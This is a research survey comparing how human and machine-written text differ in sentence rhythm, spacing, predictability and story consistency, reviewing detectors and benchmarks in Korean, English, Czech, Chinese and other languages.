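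A prompt can also change the rhythm. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 five extra instructions, including to vary line length and to match the length of the human poem. Burstiness then moved most of the way to the human level. Removing only the line-length instruction hardly changed GPT-5.2's burstiness, so the improvement probably came from the other instructions. The full set lowered the five-feature classifier's AUC from 83% to 58% on Gemini 3 and from 96% to 84% on GPT-5.2. Five native speakers studying Korean literature then ranked poems by how naturally they read as human work. On average, they gave the human poems 48.8 points out of 80, the GPT-5.2 poems written with the instructions 45.0, and those written without them 26.2.

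Spacing was harder to change. Spaces made up 18.9% of the characters in the human poems and 24.3% in the unguided machine poems. An instruction that allowed irregular spacing lowered the machine figure only to 23.6%. Korean writers, especially poets, often depart from standard spacing rules, while models tend to follow them.

Earlier work on Korean had used this habit. *KatFishNet* (2025) introduced the first benchmark for detecting machine-written Korean, with text from four models in three genres (essays, poems and paper abstracts). Its detector, also called KatFishNet, relies on spacing, comma use and the variety of parts of speech. The paper reports an average AUC 19.78% higher than the best existing method's.

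Comma habits can be specific to one model. Park and colleagues found that Qwen2-72B ended 37.6% of its lines of verse with a comma, compared with 3.3% for human poets, 2.4% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Gemini 3. That habit alone separated Qwen's poems from human ones with an AUC of 97%, but it would not help detect poems by the two newer models.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, argue that differences in length and punctuation have made Korean detectors look better than they are. Human and machine texts in the older benchmark differed in both, so a classifier that used only commas could do well. They built a new benchmark of essays, abstracts and newspaper editorials, matching the texts' lengths and adjusting punctuation to human patterns. When they applied similar controls to the older benchmark, KatFishNet's average AUC fell by 13.2 points from about 81%. On the new benchmark,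 it scored 74% on essays written entirely by a model and 53% on abstracts, but 92% on editorials, where commas remained informative. On human texts that a model had only edited, it scored between 50% and 61%.

Kim and Lee also say that models write Korean sentences of more uniform length. Their detector uses the mean and standard deviation of sentence length and a measure of how evenly sentences spread across length bands. It groups these with clause density and five comma features, so the results for the group don't show how much sentence length contributes. In all three genres, this group corrected fewer of KatFishNet's mistakes than any other, partly because KatFishNet already uses many of the same comma cues. Features of word structure, such as particles, verb endings and spacing, were the most useful group in every genre. This makes sense for Korean, which attaches much of its grammar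 to the ends of words.

### The same test in English and Czech

Studies of different languages usually differ in genre and method as well, which makes their results hard to compare. To avoid this, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) built matching collections from 500 British English texts and 676 Czech texts in many genres. A model received the first 500 words of each text and continued it, and the rest of the human text served as the comparison. Thirteen models from five companies produced about 27 million tokens of English and 21.5 million of Czech.

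In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the same researchers scored the results on dimensions of style rather than sentence length. Each dimension is a group of features that tend to occur together. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are common in stories and rare in contracts, so together they help show how narrative a text is. The English analysis has six dimensions built from 67 features, and the Czech one has eight built from 137. A model's overall score measures how far its continuations differ from the human ones across all dimensions, relative to the usual difference between the first and second parts of a human text.

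The models imitated human style much better in English than in Czech. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B differed from the human style about as little as one part of a human text differs from the other. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, scored close to 40, and the worst models in English scored barely above that, where a higher score means a larger difference from the human style. Two settings, one of Gemini 2.0 Flash and one of DeepSeek-V3, missed the human style on all eight dimensions in Czech, while no model missed it on every dimension in English.

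Part of this gap comes from how the score is calculated. The score divides each shift by a standard error, which shrinks as the number of texts grows. It then combines eight dimensions for Czech but six for English. If the models had missed by the same amount on every dimension, and human texts were equally variable in both languages, the Czech score would still be about a third higher. That is too little to explain the difference between the best models in each language.

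The benchmark is also relevant to post-training, which narrowed the style of OLMo's stories in the experiment by Li and colleagues. In English, two base models, Llama 3.1 and the older davinci-002, came closer to human style than most assistants. Milička and colleagues could not check this in Czech because Llama's Czech was unusable, while davinci-002 got stuck repeating itself at a temperature of 0 and often wrote nonsense at a temperature of 1.

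Failures like these can affect sentence length directly. If a model repeats the same sentence until it runs out of space, the passage's sentence-length CV is zero. Partial loops occurred even in models that could write coherent Czech. Milička and colleagues found the phrase "a to je to" ("and that is the") 1,921 times per million words in text from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 285 times in text from DeepSeek. The most common four-word phrase in the human Czech texts occurred about 15 times per million. Very even sentence lengths in a smaller language may therefore result from a fault that the next model doesn't have. The collections are free to download and already divided into sentences, so the spread of sentence lengths in both languages would be easy to measure.

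### Chinese, Japanese and Spanish

Other comparisons measure properties related to sentence-length variation, but not the variation itself. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), published soon after ChatGPT came out, compared human and ChatGPT answers to about 24,300 English questions and 12,900 Chinese ones. ChatGPT's answers were more predictable in both languages, whether the researchers scored whole answers or single sentences. They were also longer on average, at 198 words against 143 in English and 115 against 102 in Chinese. But the difference in length was reversed for Chinese explanations of encyclopedia topics, where people averaged 112 words and ChatGPT 77.

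Guo and colleagues also tested a detector based on how highly a language model ranks each word. On full answers, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly flagged texts, was 98% in English and 90% in Chinese. When trained and tested on single sentences, it scored 88% and 72%. The two languages needed different scoring models and sentence-splitting programs, so the results don't show whether Chinese is harder to classify or the Chinese tools were weaker.

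*Distinguishing ChatGPT(-3.5, -4)-generated and human-written papers through Japanese stylometric analysis* (2023) compared extracts from 72 Japanese-language psychology papers with 144 texts by two versions of ChatGPT. Each text had about 1,000 characters, which is enough to study common grammatical words, since they recur often, but short for studying sentence rhythm. If a Japanese sentence has 50 characters, each text contains only 20 sentences. The human extracts also consisted of sentences picked at random from across a paper. This gives a fair sample of sentence lengths but loses their order, so the extracts can't show whether a writer alternates between long and short sentences.

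According to Terčon and Dobrovoljc, a 2023 study by Simon and colleagues found that machine text in English and Spanish almost always put the subject first, then the verb, then the object, and that human writers varied the order noticeably more. Spanish word order is freer than English. For example, "the train arrived" can be "el tren llegó" or "llegó el tren". Both versions have three words, so sentence-length variation would not reveal the difference in word order.

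### Why one threshold cannot serve every language

A detector that flagged any text with a sentence-length CV below 0.64, the midpoint between the French presidents and their imitations, would flag the New York Times journalists, whose CV is about 0.57. Some of the difference between the presidents and the journalists comes from genre, since a speech can mix one-word exclamations with very long sentences, and the opening of a news article rarely does. The two studies also measured sentence length differently. The newspaper study counted punctuation marks as tokens, while the French study counted only words and treated "parce que" ("because") as one word because dictionaries list it that way.

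Differences in punctuation and capitalisation also affect where a program divides sentences. German writes dates with a full stop after the day, as in "am 3. Mai" ("on 3 May"). Because German capitalises the names of months, a program that looks for a full stop followed by a capital letter will wrongly split the sentence after "3." Czech also puts a full stop after the day but writes months in lower case, so the same program handles "3. května" correctly. Chinese writers often use commas to join clauses that an English writer would make into separate sentences. A program that splits Chinese text only at full stops can therefore produce much longer sentences than one that also splits at commas.

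Counting words is no easier. Chinese and Japanese don't normally put spaces between words, so a program has to split the text into words, and different programs split it differently. In Korean, counting the units between spaces mixes up sentence length with spacing, which is a separate marker. If people leave out spaces that models put in, the same sentence has fewer "words" when a person writes it. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by counting characters.

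Measuring sentence length in a model's tokens creates a different bias. In the English and Czech collections, 4,096 tokens held about 3,500 English words but about 2,500 Czech ones. A standard deviation measured in tokens would therefore make Czech sentences look more varied than English ones with the same number of words.

The CV doesn't change if every sentence shortens by the same proportion, but differences between languages are less regular. Spanish and Czech usually leave out subject pronouns, so "I am hungry" becomes "tengo hambre" in Spanish. Removing one word shortens a three-word sentence by a third but hardly affects a 30-word sentence. Three sentences of 3, 15 and 30 words have a CV of 0.69. If each loses one word, the CV rises to 0.74, although the content and rhythm are almost the same.

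Genre norms can matter as much as the language. Kim and Lee tested their detector on text written entirely by models in three Korean genres, and its AUC was 99.6% for newspaper editorials, 91% for essays and 74% for paper abstracts. They attribute the difference to the fixed conventions of abstracts, which leave both people and models little room for a style of their own. Differences in the number of training texts per genre may also have contributed. They advise against using such detectors to judge academic misconduct without further checks, because people who write in a dialect or learned Korean as a second language may differ from the writers in the training data.

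## Does machine text vary less in predictability?

In its other modern meaning, burstiness is variation in how predictable a text's words are. In the popular account, human writing alternates between obvious and surprising words, while a language model's prose stays uniformly predictable. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) argue the reverse, that predictability is even in human prose and fluctuates sharply in machine prose, especially when a model is following instructions. Detectors based on each claim work fairly well on some texts, which is possible because they measure different things.

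### From a passage to a curve

In all the studies, a program first runs a passage through a scoring model, usually not the model that wrote it, and records one number for each token. A 200-token passage becomes a curve of about 200 values.

That number can be surprisal or entropy, and the two curves can look quite different. Surprisal depends on the word the writer chose, while entropy depends only on the words before it. After "Once upon a", a model is almost certain that "time" comes next, so entropy is low. If the writer puts "Tuesday" there instead, surprisal spikes but entropy stays low. After "Her name was", entropy is high whatever name follows.

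The researchers then have to reduce the curve to a few numbers, and how they do this matters as much as which curve they choose. Here are two invented passages of eight words each.

| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of each word, in bits | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 2 |
| Average change from one word to the next | 0.57 | 4 |
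| Means of the first and last four words | 1 and 5 | 3 and 3 |

If each passage consists of two four-word sentences, A is burstier from sentence to sentence and B is burstier from word to word, although both have the same standard deviation. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar distinction for models' step-by-step reasoning. Information can be spread evenly over the whole text but change sharply between neighbouring steps, or be spread unevenly overall but change gradually from step to step.

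### Evidence that human text is more uneven

*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, which introduced a detector called DivEye, compared 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo on similar topics. Surprisal, measured with GPT-2, generally varied more within the human essays.

Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *SenFlow*, offer an explanation in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*. At each position, they divide the vocabulary into a "head", such as the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, and a "tail" containing the rest. Under common sampling settings, a model chooses mostly head tokens, while people choose tail tokens more often.

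If we ignore differences within each group, the variance depends on the share of tail words, γ, and on the gap between the average surprisals of tail and head words:

variance = γ(1 − γ)(μ_tail − μ_head)²

Suppose head words average 1 bit and tail words average 9 bits. Suppose also that people choose tail words 20% of the time and a model chooses them 5% of the time. The variance is then 0.20 × 0.80 × 64 = 10.2 for people and 0.05 × 0.95 × 64 = 3.0 for the model. The standard deviations are 3.2 and 1.7 bits.

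Luo and colleagues tested the premise by comparing human-written news, stories and Reddit explanations with continuations by Llama 2 13B. The human texts generally contained more tail words, although the gap was small in news. Looser sampling shrank the difference, as the explanation implies it should, and at temperatures above 1.2 machine text could vary more than human text. The lower variation in machine text is therefore partly a result of the sampling settings.

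Their measure, "spectral energy", comes from breaking the curve into waves of different frequencies. But they show that the average energy equals the variance multiplied by the length of the text. Shuffling the values would not change this average, so it cannot distinguish passage A from passage B.

### Adding the missing surprises

If machine text differs only in having too few unlikely words, adding some should make it look human. Sasse and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a method called Burst Sampling. They ranked tokens by probability, grouped the ranks into bands (the top 10, the rest of the top 100, the rest of the top 1,000, and so on), and counted how often human writers used each band. To generate each token, the method picked a band at random, weighted by the human frequencies, then picked a token from that band according to the model's probabilities.

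They compared the results with human text on perplexity, several kinds of burstiness and other metrics. For each metric they calculated a separation score, which is 0 if the human and machine distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For Vicuna, the chat-trained model, Burst Sampling gave an average separation of 0.51, compared with 0.60 to 0.72 for ordinary sampling settings. For LLaMA, the base model, it gave 0.50, while the best ordinary settings gave 0.26.

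LLaMA's text also became less fluent, scoring 0.60 on an automatic test where human text scored 0.78. One sample contains the phrase "young practising physincin". Sasse and colleagues suggest that the method corrects Vicuna's overconfidence, whereas LLaMA's training had already matched its probabilities to human text. Even for Vicuna the gain was limited, since a classifier that used all the metrics had an average F1 score of 99% across the sampling methods, and text from Burst Sampling was only slightly harder to detect than the rest.

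A weakness of the method is that it ignores context when it picks a band. It is as likely to force a very improbable word after "Once upon a" as after "Her name was". It therefore copies how often people use unlikely words but not where they put them.

### Uniform information density

The argument that human prose varies less in predictability than machine text starts from uniform information density, the idea that people spread information fairly evenly so that others can keep up. For example, English speakers can say "I know the boat sank" or "I know that the boat sank". The theory predicts that they will include "that" more often when the clause is unexpected, because the extra word spreads the surprise over more words.

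The theory allows surprisal to vary within a text. *Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language* (Ou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes evenness as a long-run tendency with natural fluctuations around it. It cites earlier work in which surprisal rose near the beginning of paragraphs and dropped suddenly near the end.

Detection researchers have drawn opposite predictions from this theory, so only measurements can settle the question. The DivEye paper argues that people aim for evenness but often depart from it, while models get unnaturally close to it. Wang and colleagues argue that people achieve evenness by preparing readers for difficult ideas, while models concentrate uncertainty at a few "forking" tokens, such as "however" or "thus", with predictable stretches in between. They also expect instructions to sharpen these peaks of uncertainty.

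Wang and colleagues count a position on the entropy curve as a peak if its entropy is higher than at both neighbouring positions. To measure a peak's prominence, they look in each direction until the curve rises above the peak or the text ends, and note the lowest point on each side. The prominence is the peak's height above the higher of those two points. They add up the prominences, then divide by the number of tokens and by the text's mean entropy.

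Suppose the entropies are 1, 4, 2, 3 and 1 bits. The peak of 4 has a prominence of 3, and the peak of 3 has a prominence of 1, because the dip between the peaks falls only to 2. The total is 4, or 0.8 per token. Dividing by the mean entropy of 2.2 gives a score of 0.36.

They tested this score on text that five assistant models wrote in response to instructions, paired with human text of the same length from seven collections. They gave the detector only the text, not the instructions. Its AUC averaged 87%, where guessing gives 50%, and reached 96% on stories and 97% on Reddit explanations. Binoculars, a detector that compares two models' predictions, averaged only 60% on the same texts.

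### The effect of dividing by the mean

The last step of the calculation, dividing by mean entropy, explains much of the apparent conflict. Without this step, the average AUC falls from 87% to 60%. Before division, the peaks were larger in machine text for stories (AUC 79%) and BBC news (72%), but slightly larger in human text for Reddit explanations (46%) and biomedical answers (41%).

On the Reddit explanations, dividing by mean entropy raised the AUC from 46% to 97%. Much of that improvement comes from the mean, because human text usually has higher entropy. Mean entropy alone scored 93% on these explanations and 81% across all seven collections. The peaks add information, since the combined score averaged 87%. But the evidence better supports the claim that machine prose has high entropy peaks relative to its low average than the claim that its peaks are high in absolute terms.

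The head-and-tail example shows how this can happen. The human text had a mean surprisal of 2.6 bits and a standard deviation of 3.2, while the machine text had a mean of 1.4 bits and a standard deviation of 1.7. Dividing each standard deviation by its mean gives coefficients of variation of 1.23 for the human text and 1.25 for the machine text. The machine text therefore varies slightly more relative to its mean, although the human text varies nearly twice as much in bits.

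The choice of curve, scoring model and machine text may also matter.

| Study | Curve and scoring model | Machine text | Summary | Which varied more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* | Surprisal, GPT-2 | Essays by GPT-4 Turbo | Variance | Human |
| Luo and colleagues | Surprisal, GPT-J | Continuations by Llama 2 13B | Variance | Human |
| Wang and colleagues | Entropy, Qwen3.5-2B | Five assistants following instructions | Peaks per token | Depends on the collection |
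| Wang and colleagues | Entropy, Qwen3.5-2B | The same | Peaks divided by mean entropy | Machine |

Instructions probably aren't the main reason for the disagreement. GPT-4 Turbo, a chat model that writes on request, still produced essays with lower variance than the human ones. When Wang and colleagues had one model continue human openings without instructions, the relative peaks in its text were smaller than with instructions but still larger than in human text.

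The choice of scoring model has a clearer effect. When each source model scored its own text, the AUC of the undivided peaks fell to 40%, which means that human text tended to have larger peaks. The AUC of the relative score fell to 73%.

Some real disagreement may remain over stories. Machine text had larger entropy peaks in one study, but human text probably had more variable surprisal in the work by Luo and colleagues. Neither team applied the other's measure to its own texts, and the models they tested are years apart. All three papers work token by token, so none of them tests whether predictability varies less from sentence to sentence in machine text, which GPTZero's burstiness score originally measured.

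### The order of the surprises

Variance doesn't measure order, but the pattern of surprisal from one word to the next may remain a useful marker for longer as models improve. Chen and Khisti (2025), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, built a detector called SurpMark on this pattern. It sorts surprisal values into about six or seven levels, from predictable to very surprising, and counts how often each level follows itself or another. It then checks whether these counts are closer to those from human texts or machine texts. With just two levels, passage A would mostly stay at the same level, while passage B would switch at every word.

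Chen and Khisti found that machine text jumped more readily than human text from a predictable stretch to a highly surprising word, and then tended to return at once to predictable words. Text from stronger models had almost the same overall distribution of surprisal as human text, but still differed in these transitions. On text from GPT-5-Chat, average likelihood had an AUC of 50%, no better than guessing, while SurpMark scored 78 to 81%. The transitions fit brief, sharp spikes better than a flat curve, but they were measured in surprisal, not entropy.

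Ou and colleagues looked for longer patterns, in which surprisal rises and falls at regular intervals. Their program breaks the surprisal curve into waves of different lengths and measures the strength of each. It shuffles the curve 100 times and keeps only waves stronger than the strongest wave in about 90% of the shuffled versions. It then compares the curve with a copy of itself shifted by the length of the wave, and accepts the cycle if the match is especially good around that shift. In one newspaper's television listings, which repeat the same layout, it found a cycle of about 52 tokens.

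The table shows the share of documents with at least one accepted cycle.

| Collection and model | Documents in each group | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news, LLaMA 3 70B | 5,000 | 14.8% | 30.1% |
| Chinese news, Qwen2 72B | 5,000 | 18.9% | 24.6% |
| XSum (BBC news), GPT-4o | 150 | 3.3% | 7.3% |

The GPT-4o comparison rests on only 5 human and 11 machine documents, so the difference could be due to chance. The other two comparisons are much more reliable. Some of the cycles must be accidents, because about one in ten randomly ordered texts would pass the shuffling step. Among *Wall Street Journal* articles, 8.8% passed, which is no more than chance would produce. Among the BBC texts, 20.6% of the human documents and 37.6% of the machine documents passed.

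Repeated phrases explain only a little of the difference. Ou and colleagues checked 150 of the LLaMA documents with cycles and found repeated phrases or sentences in 11. Removing the same proportion from the whole group would lower the share of machine texts with cycles from 30.1% to 27.9%. Ou and colleagues suggest that models also give successive paragraphs similar structures, which would fit the larger gap in cycles longer than 50 tokens. A curve has to rise and fall to have a cycle, so these machine texts were more regular, not flatter, though most had no accepted cycle.

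Compression tests also give evidence of regularity, and they don't depend on a scoring model. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) compressed human and machine texts with gzip, a program that shrinks files by storing repeated strings only once. Among texts of about 480 words, word use was about equally even in both groups, but the machine texts compressed more. After about 20 sentences, machine text became steadily more compressible as it grew longer, while the compressibility of human text levelled off.

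Compression measures repetition rather than swings in surprisal, so this result is evidence that machine text is more regular, but it doesn't show that its surprisal varies less. Two of the six models were base models, which can get stuck repeating themselves, and an unusually large number of the machine texts were very compressible. These loops may explain part of the average difference. The gap between human and machine text was smaller in short social media posts.

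### How well the detectors work

DivEye summarises the surprisal curve with nine numbers and feeds them to a trained classifier. Four describe the distribution of surprisal, two the changes between neighbouring tokens, and three the changes in those changes. The last group contributed most to the classifier's decisions, at 39%. One of the nine, the average change between neighbouring tokens, should contribute very little because all the values between the first and last cancel out.

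*DWT-Fusion* (Özdaş and Osmanoğlu, 2026) uses wavelets, which separate slow trends in a curve from local swings. Wavelets can show where the swings occur and how long they last, which a total for the whole curve cannot. Its best version combines several wavelet settings by weighted vote.

All four detectors do much better on some collections than on others.

| Detector | A high AUC | A low AUC |
|---|---|---|
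| DivEye | 98% on the RAID benchmark | 86% on a model absent from its training data |
| DWT-Fusion | 99% on HC3, which contains early ChatGPT answers | 75% on MAGE, which mixes many genres and models |
| SurpMark | 95% on Llama 2 70B in mixed genres | 78% on average for three closed models |
| Relative entropy peaks | 97% on Reddit explanations | 56% on biomedical answers |

These measures often work poorly on short texts, which contain few surprises to measure. Luo and colleagues found their measure weak at 30 words, and SurpMark improved rapidly up to about 150 to 200 tokens. The entropy-peak score failed on biomedical answers of only about 33 tokens each. Wang and colleagues attribute this to specialised terms, which make human technical writing spike in the same way as machine text, but the short length may also have contributed. The variance signal is also weaker in text that mixes human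 and machine passages, or that one wrote and the other edited.

A detector can also fail because of its scoring model. On text from one OLMo model, the entropy-peak score had an AUC of 89% with Qwen3.5-2B as the scorer but only 60% with the older Falcon 7B.

A detector with a high AUC can still misclassify many texts. On the mixed MAGE texts, DivEye had an AUC of 88% but misclassified 26% of the human ones. When Chen and Khisti set SurpMark to flag 5% of human texts in mixed genres, it caught 63% of the texts by Llama 2 70B, 47% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34% of those by Claude Instant. They also warn that human texts the scoring model saw during training may have smoother curves, which could lead the detector to flag well-known human texts.

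## How often generated stories contradict themselves

The second marker, narrative contradiction, is harder to measure than sentence length or surprisal because researchers have to define what counts as a contradiction, search stories for examples and estimate how many they missed. Two projects have done all three. One compared human fairy tales with machine retellings, and the other counted errors in long stories by 33 models and writing systems.

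### A formal definition

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, treat a story as a set F of propositions that are true in its fictional world. A proposition φ in that set is a continuity error if the rest of the set implies that φ is false:

F \ {φ} ⟹ ¬φ

F \ {φ} means the set F without φ. In the earlier example, Marta sells her father's boat to a neighbour and later rows it across the bay. If the story also establishes that the neighbour kept the boat locked up all summer, the other facts imply that Marta didn't row it, so the rowing is a continuity error.

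A story's stated facts often contradict each other only when readers add common knowledge. A well-known complaint about *Citizen Kane* is that Kane dies alone, so nobody could have heard the last word that reporters spend the film investigating. The film doesn't have to state that a person who is alone has no listeners. Ahuja and colleagues therefore extend the definition to include readers' beliefs about the real world, unless the story gives a reason to drop them.

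This idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. The Sherlock Holmes stories never state that Baker Street is closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, but readers can assume it is, because nothing suggests that Holmes's London is laid out differently from the real city. Readers of fairy tales, however, can't assume that horses don't talk.

The definition doesn't identify which of two conflicting statements is the mistake, since the sale of the boat and the rowing each rule out the other. It would also make every proposition in the story an error after a single slip, because in standard logic a contradiction implies everything. Ahuja and colleagues accept that this is too strict, since readers can still follow a story in which a character's wound moves, and they leave fixing the definition to philosophers.

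They list five kinds of plot hole: continuity errors, out-of-character behaviour, factual errors about the real world, impossible events and unresolved storylines. They argue that out-of-character behaviour and impossible events can also count as continuity errors, because both conflict with something the story has established.

### Planting errors in human stories

Ahuja and colleagues needed stories with contradictions in known places to test whether anyone could find them, so they altered human-written stories. A language model split each story into three acts, listed what the first act established about the characters and setting, and rated how much each fact mattered later. The researchers kept facts of middling importance, because reversing a trivial fact would change nothing and reversing a vital one would make the plot incoherent.

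Next, a model rewrote the whole story as if the chosen fact were false. The researchers joined the original first act to the second and third acts of the rewritten version, so that the opening conflicted with what followed. Finally, a model checked the changed lines five times, and the researchers kept the story only if at least four checks found a contradiction.

One of the altered stories is about a Vermont farmer named Eckert. In the opening, nobody knows anything about his past because he never speaks of his own affairs. After he disappears, his neighbours in the altered version trade theories influenced by "the personal stories Eckert had shared over the years".

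At least three people then judged each altered story. A majority confirmed only about 70% of the planted errors, although all had passed the automatic check. That left 207 stories with errors, and the researchers added 207 unaltered ones. The stories are mostly fairy tales, myths and legends, and average 731 words.

Nine undergraduates studying English tried the task on 50 of these stories, with three answers per story. They correctly judged whether a story contained an error 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They caught 64% of the planted errors, and 84% of the stories they flagged contained one. There were equal numbers of altered and unaltered stories, which means they wrongly flagged about 12% of the unaltered ones.

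The students knew they were looking for contradictions, the stories took only a few minutes to read, and the researchers paid a bonus for accuracy. Someone reading for pleasure would probably notice fewer contradictions.

The best language model in the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also right 76% of the time. On a second set of stories, averaging about 2,700 words, the most accurate model was right only 61% of the time. People mostly overlooked details, while models misinterpreted the story, for example by labeling a bluffing character inconsistent, miscounting the characters still alive, or treating magic in a fairy tale as a logical error.

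### Fairy tales and their machine retellings

Ahuja and colleagues then looked for contradictions that nobody had planted. They asked several models to retell the 207 unaltered stories in a modern setting, and to summarise 200 other fairy tales in about 1,000 words each. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to flag errors and then to check each one it had flagged.

| Task | Human originals flagged | Machine versions flagged |
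|---|---|---|
| Modern retellings | 14% | 27% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 53% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Summaries | 31% | 45% (GPT-4o) or more |

Some of these errors have clear causes. In one original story, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon gave chase when he should have been asleep. In the retellings, models sometimes moved a magical event into the modern world without changing the rest of the story to fit. A horse that talks to its owner is normal in a fairy tale, but it should surprise people in a modern city.

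False alarms by the flagging model account for most of the 14%. On the test with planted errors, the model caught 63% of the errors and 81% of its flags were correct, which means it wrongly flagged about 15% of unaltered stories. Those same stories were the originals in the retelling comparison. A few of the flags may have been right. When people reviewed 37 flags that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had raised on unaltered stories without the second step, they agreed with eight, and the researchers left those stories out of the benchmark's final scores.

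The 31% figure has the same weakness. The flagging model's false-alarm rate also works out at about 31% on the longer test stories, which come from the same collection as the stories that were summarised. But the model raises fewer false alarms on short texts, and the summaries were short, so this comparison may understate how often summarising introduces an error.

A rough correction is possible for the retellings. If the model caught 63% of real errors and wrongly flagged 15% of clean stories there too, the share of retellings with a real error would be

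(0.27 − 0.15) / (0.63 − 0.15) = 0.25

for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and by the same formula 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini. Both estimates assume that the flagging model works equally well on retellings and on the test stories. It may not, since a modern setting makes leftover magic look like a mistake. Still, the retellings probably do contain more contradictions than the originals.

The difference is of little use for judging one story. Suppose an editor has equal numbers of human tales and machine retellings, and the model flags one. The chance that a machine wrote it is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%, if the retellings are as consistent as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, and 79% if they are as inconsistent as GPT-4o-mini's. If only one story in ten is a retelling, these chances fall to 18% and 30%, so humans wrote most of the flagged stories. When the numbers are equal, an unflagged story still has a 35% to 46% chance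 of being a machine's.

### ConStory-Bench

A writer is unlikely to forget much in a 700-word story. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, March 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, which tests consistency in much longer stories. (A different team wrote *Narrative Flattening*.) Most of its 2,000 prompts ask for 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a situation, while others supply an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect.

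The benchmark divides errors into five categories with 19 subtypes.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates; effects without causes; abandoned plot elements |
| Characterisation | Forgotten experiences; knowledge a character couldn't have |
| World-building | Broken rules of magic; towns that change location |
| Factual detail | Changes in eye colour, names or numbers |
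| Narrative and style | Unexplained shifts in viewpoint, tone or style |

Some items on this list don't meet the definition of a continuity error. An abandoned plot element is a loose end, and a change of style doesn't conflict with any fact in the story.

An automatic checker using OpenAI's o4-mini model searches each story for one category of error at a time. It picks out passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions and a reason, so that a person can review the decision. The main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words, which Li and colleagues calculate for each story and then average over stories.

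| Model | Average words per story | Errors per 10,000 words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.113 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.520 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3,724 | 0.541 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.711 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 3,227 | 1.300 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.447 | 0.38 |

The last column is the most useful for judging a single story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.37 detected errors a story, so at least 63% of its stories had none. The share is exactly 63% if no story had more than one error, and higher if some did. At least 91% of GPT-5's stories, which were around 9,000 words each, had no detected errors.

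The score per 10,000 words can mislead when stories differ in length. GPT-4o had as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its score is six times as high because its stories were about a seventh as long. None of them reached 3,000 words, although most prompts asked for at least 8,000. A model can avoid contradictions by writing less, so Li and colleagues also rank the models within each prompt by a measure that rewards length.

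Most models made errors of factual detail and timeline most often. Prompts that gave only a situation usually produced more errors than other kinds of prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.67 errors per 10,000 words on situation-only prompts and between 0.39 and 0.50 on the others, possibly because a model with no supplied material has to invent more facts and keep them consistent.

### Where the errors fall

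Li and colleagues recorded where a story established each fact and where it contradicted it, for seven of the 19 subtypes. In six of the seven, the fact came on average 20% to 24% of the way through and the contradiction 34% to 49% of the way through. The average gap was widest for geography, such as a town that changes location, at 31% of the story's length, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. It was narrowest for confusions of viewpoint, such as a slip from "she" to "I", at under 5%, or fewer than 450 words.

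Contradictions therefore cluster near or before the middle of a story, earlier than one would expect if models simply forgot more as they went on. For comparison, two points chosen at random would fall, on average, a third and two-thirds of the way through. Contradictions may appear early because models establish most checkable details near the start and soon return to them, or because the checker compares later passages less thoroughly.

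Longer stories contained more errors. Li and colleagues describe the increase as roughly linear, with a correlation between length and errors of 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These correlations appear to be based on average error counts for bands of story length, so they don't predict the number of errors in any single story.

Entropy, the measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, was also higher where errors occurred. Li and colleagues tested two versions of the open model Qwen3. In the smaller version, entropy averaged 1.28 bits in passages with errors and 1.07 bits over whole stories, a difference of 19%. In the larger version, the averages were 1.28 and 1.14 bits, a difference of 12%. The researchers suggest that a writing program could check its facts when entropy rises.

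The higher entropy is weaker evidence about causes than it seems, because it may come partly from the kind of passage and not from the error. Contradictions often involve names, dates, numbers and physical descriptions, and a model has many plausible options for such words even when it chooses correctly. The published comparison is with the whole text, including common phrases such as "of the" and "and then". A fairer comparison would be between wrong and correct details of the same kind, such as eye colours.

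### How many errors the checker misses

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a Qwen3 model write 200 stories with a total of 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 from each category. Two professional web novelists also read all the stories and listed the errors they found.

The checker found 550 of the 1,000 errors (55%), and 88% of its alarms were correct. The novelists found far fewer, either 171 (17.1%) according to the paper's text or an average of 138.5 (13.9%) according to its table. By the table, they noticed about 24% of the characterisation errors and 20% of the timeline errors, but only 7% of the errors in factual detail. Errors in factual detail, such as changes of name, number or eye colour, are among the most common in machine stories.

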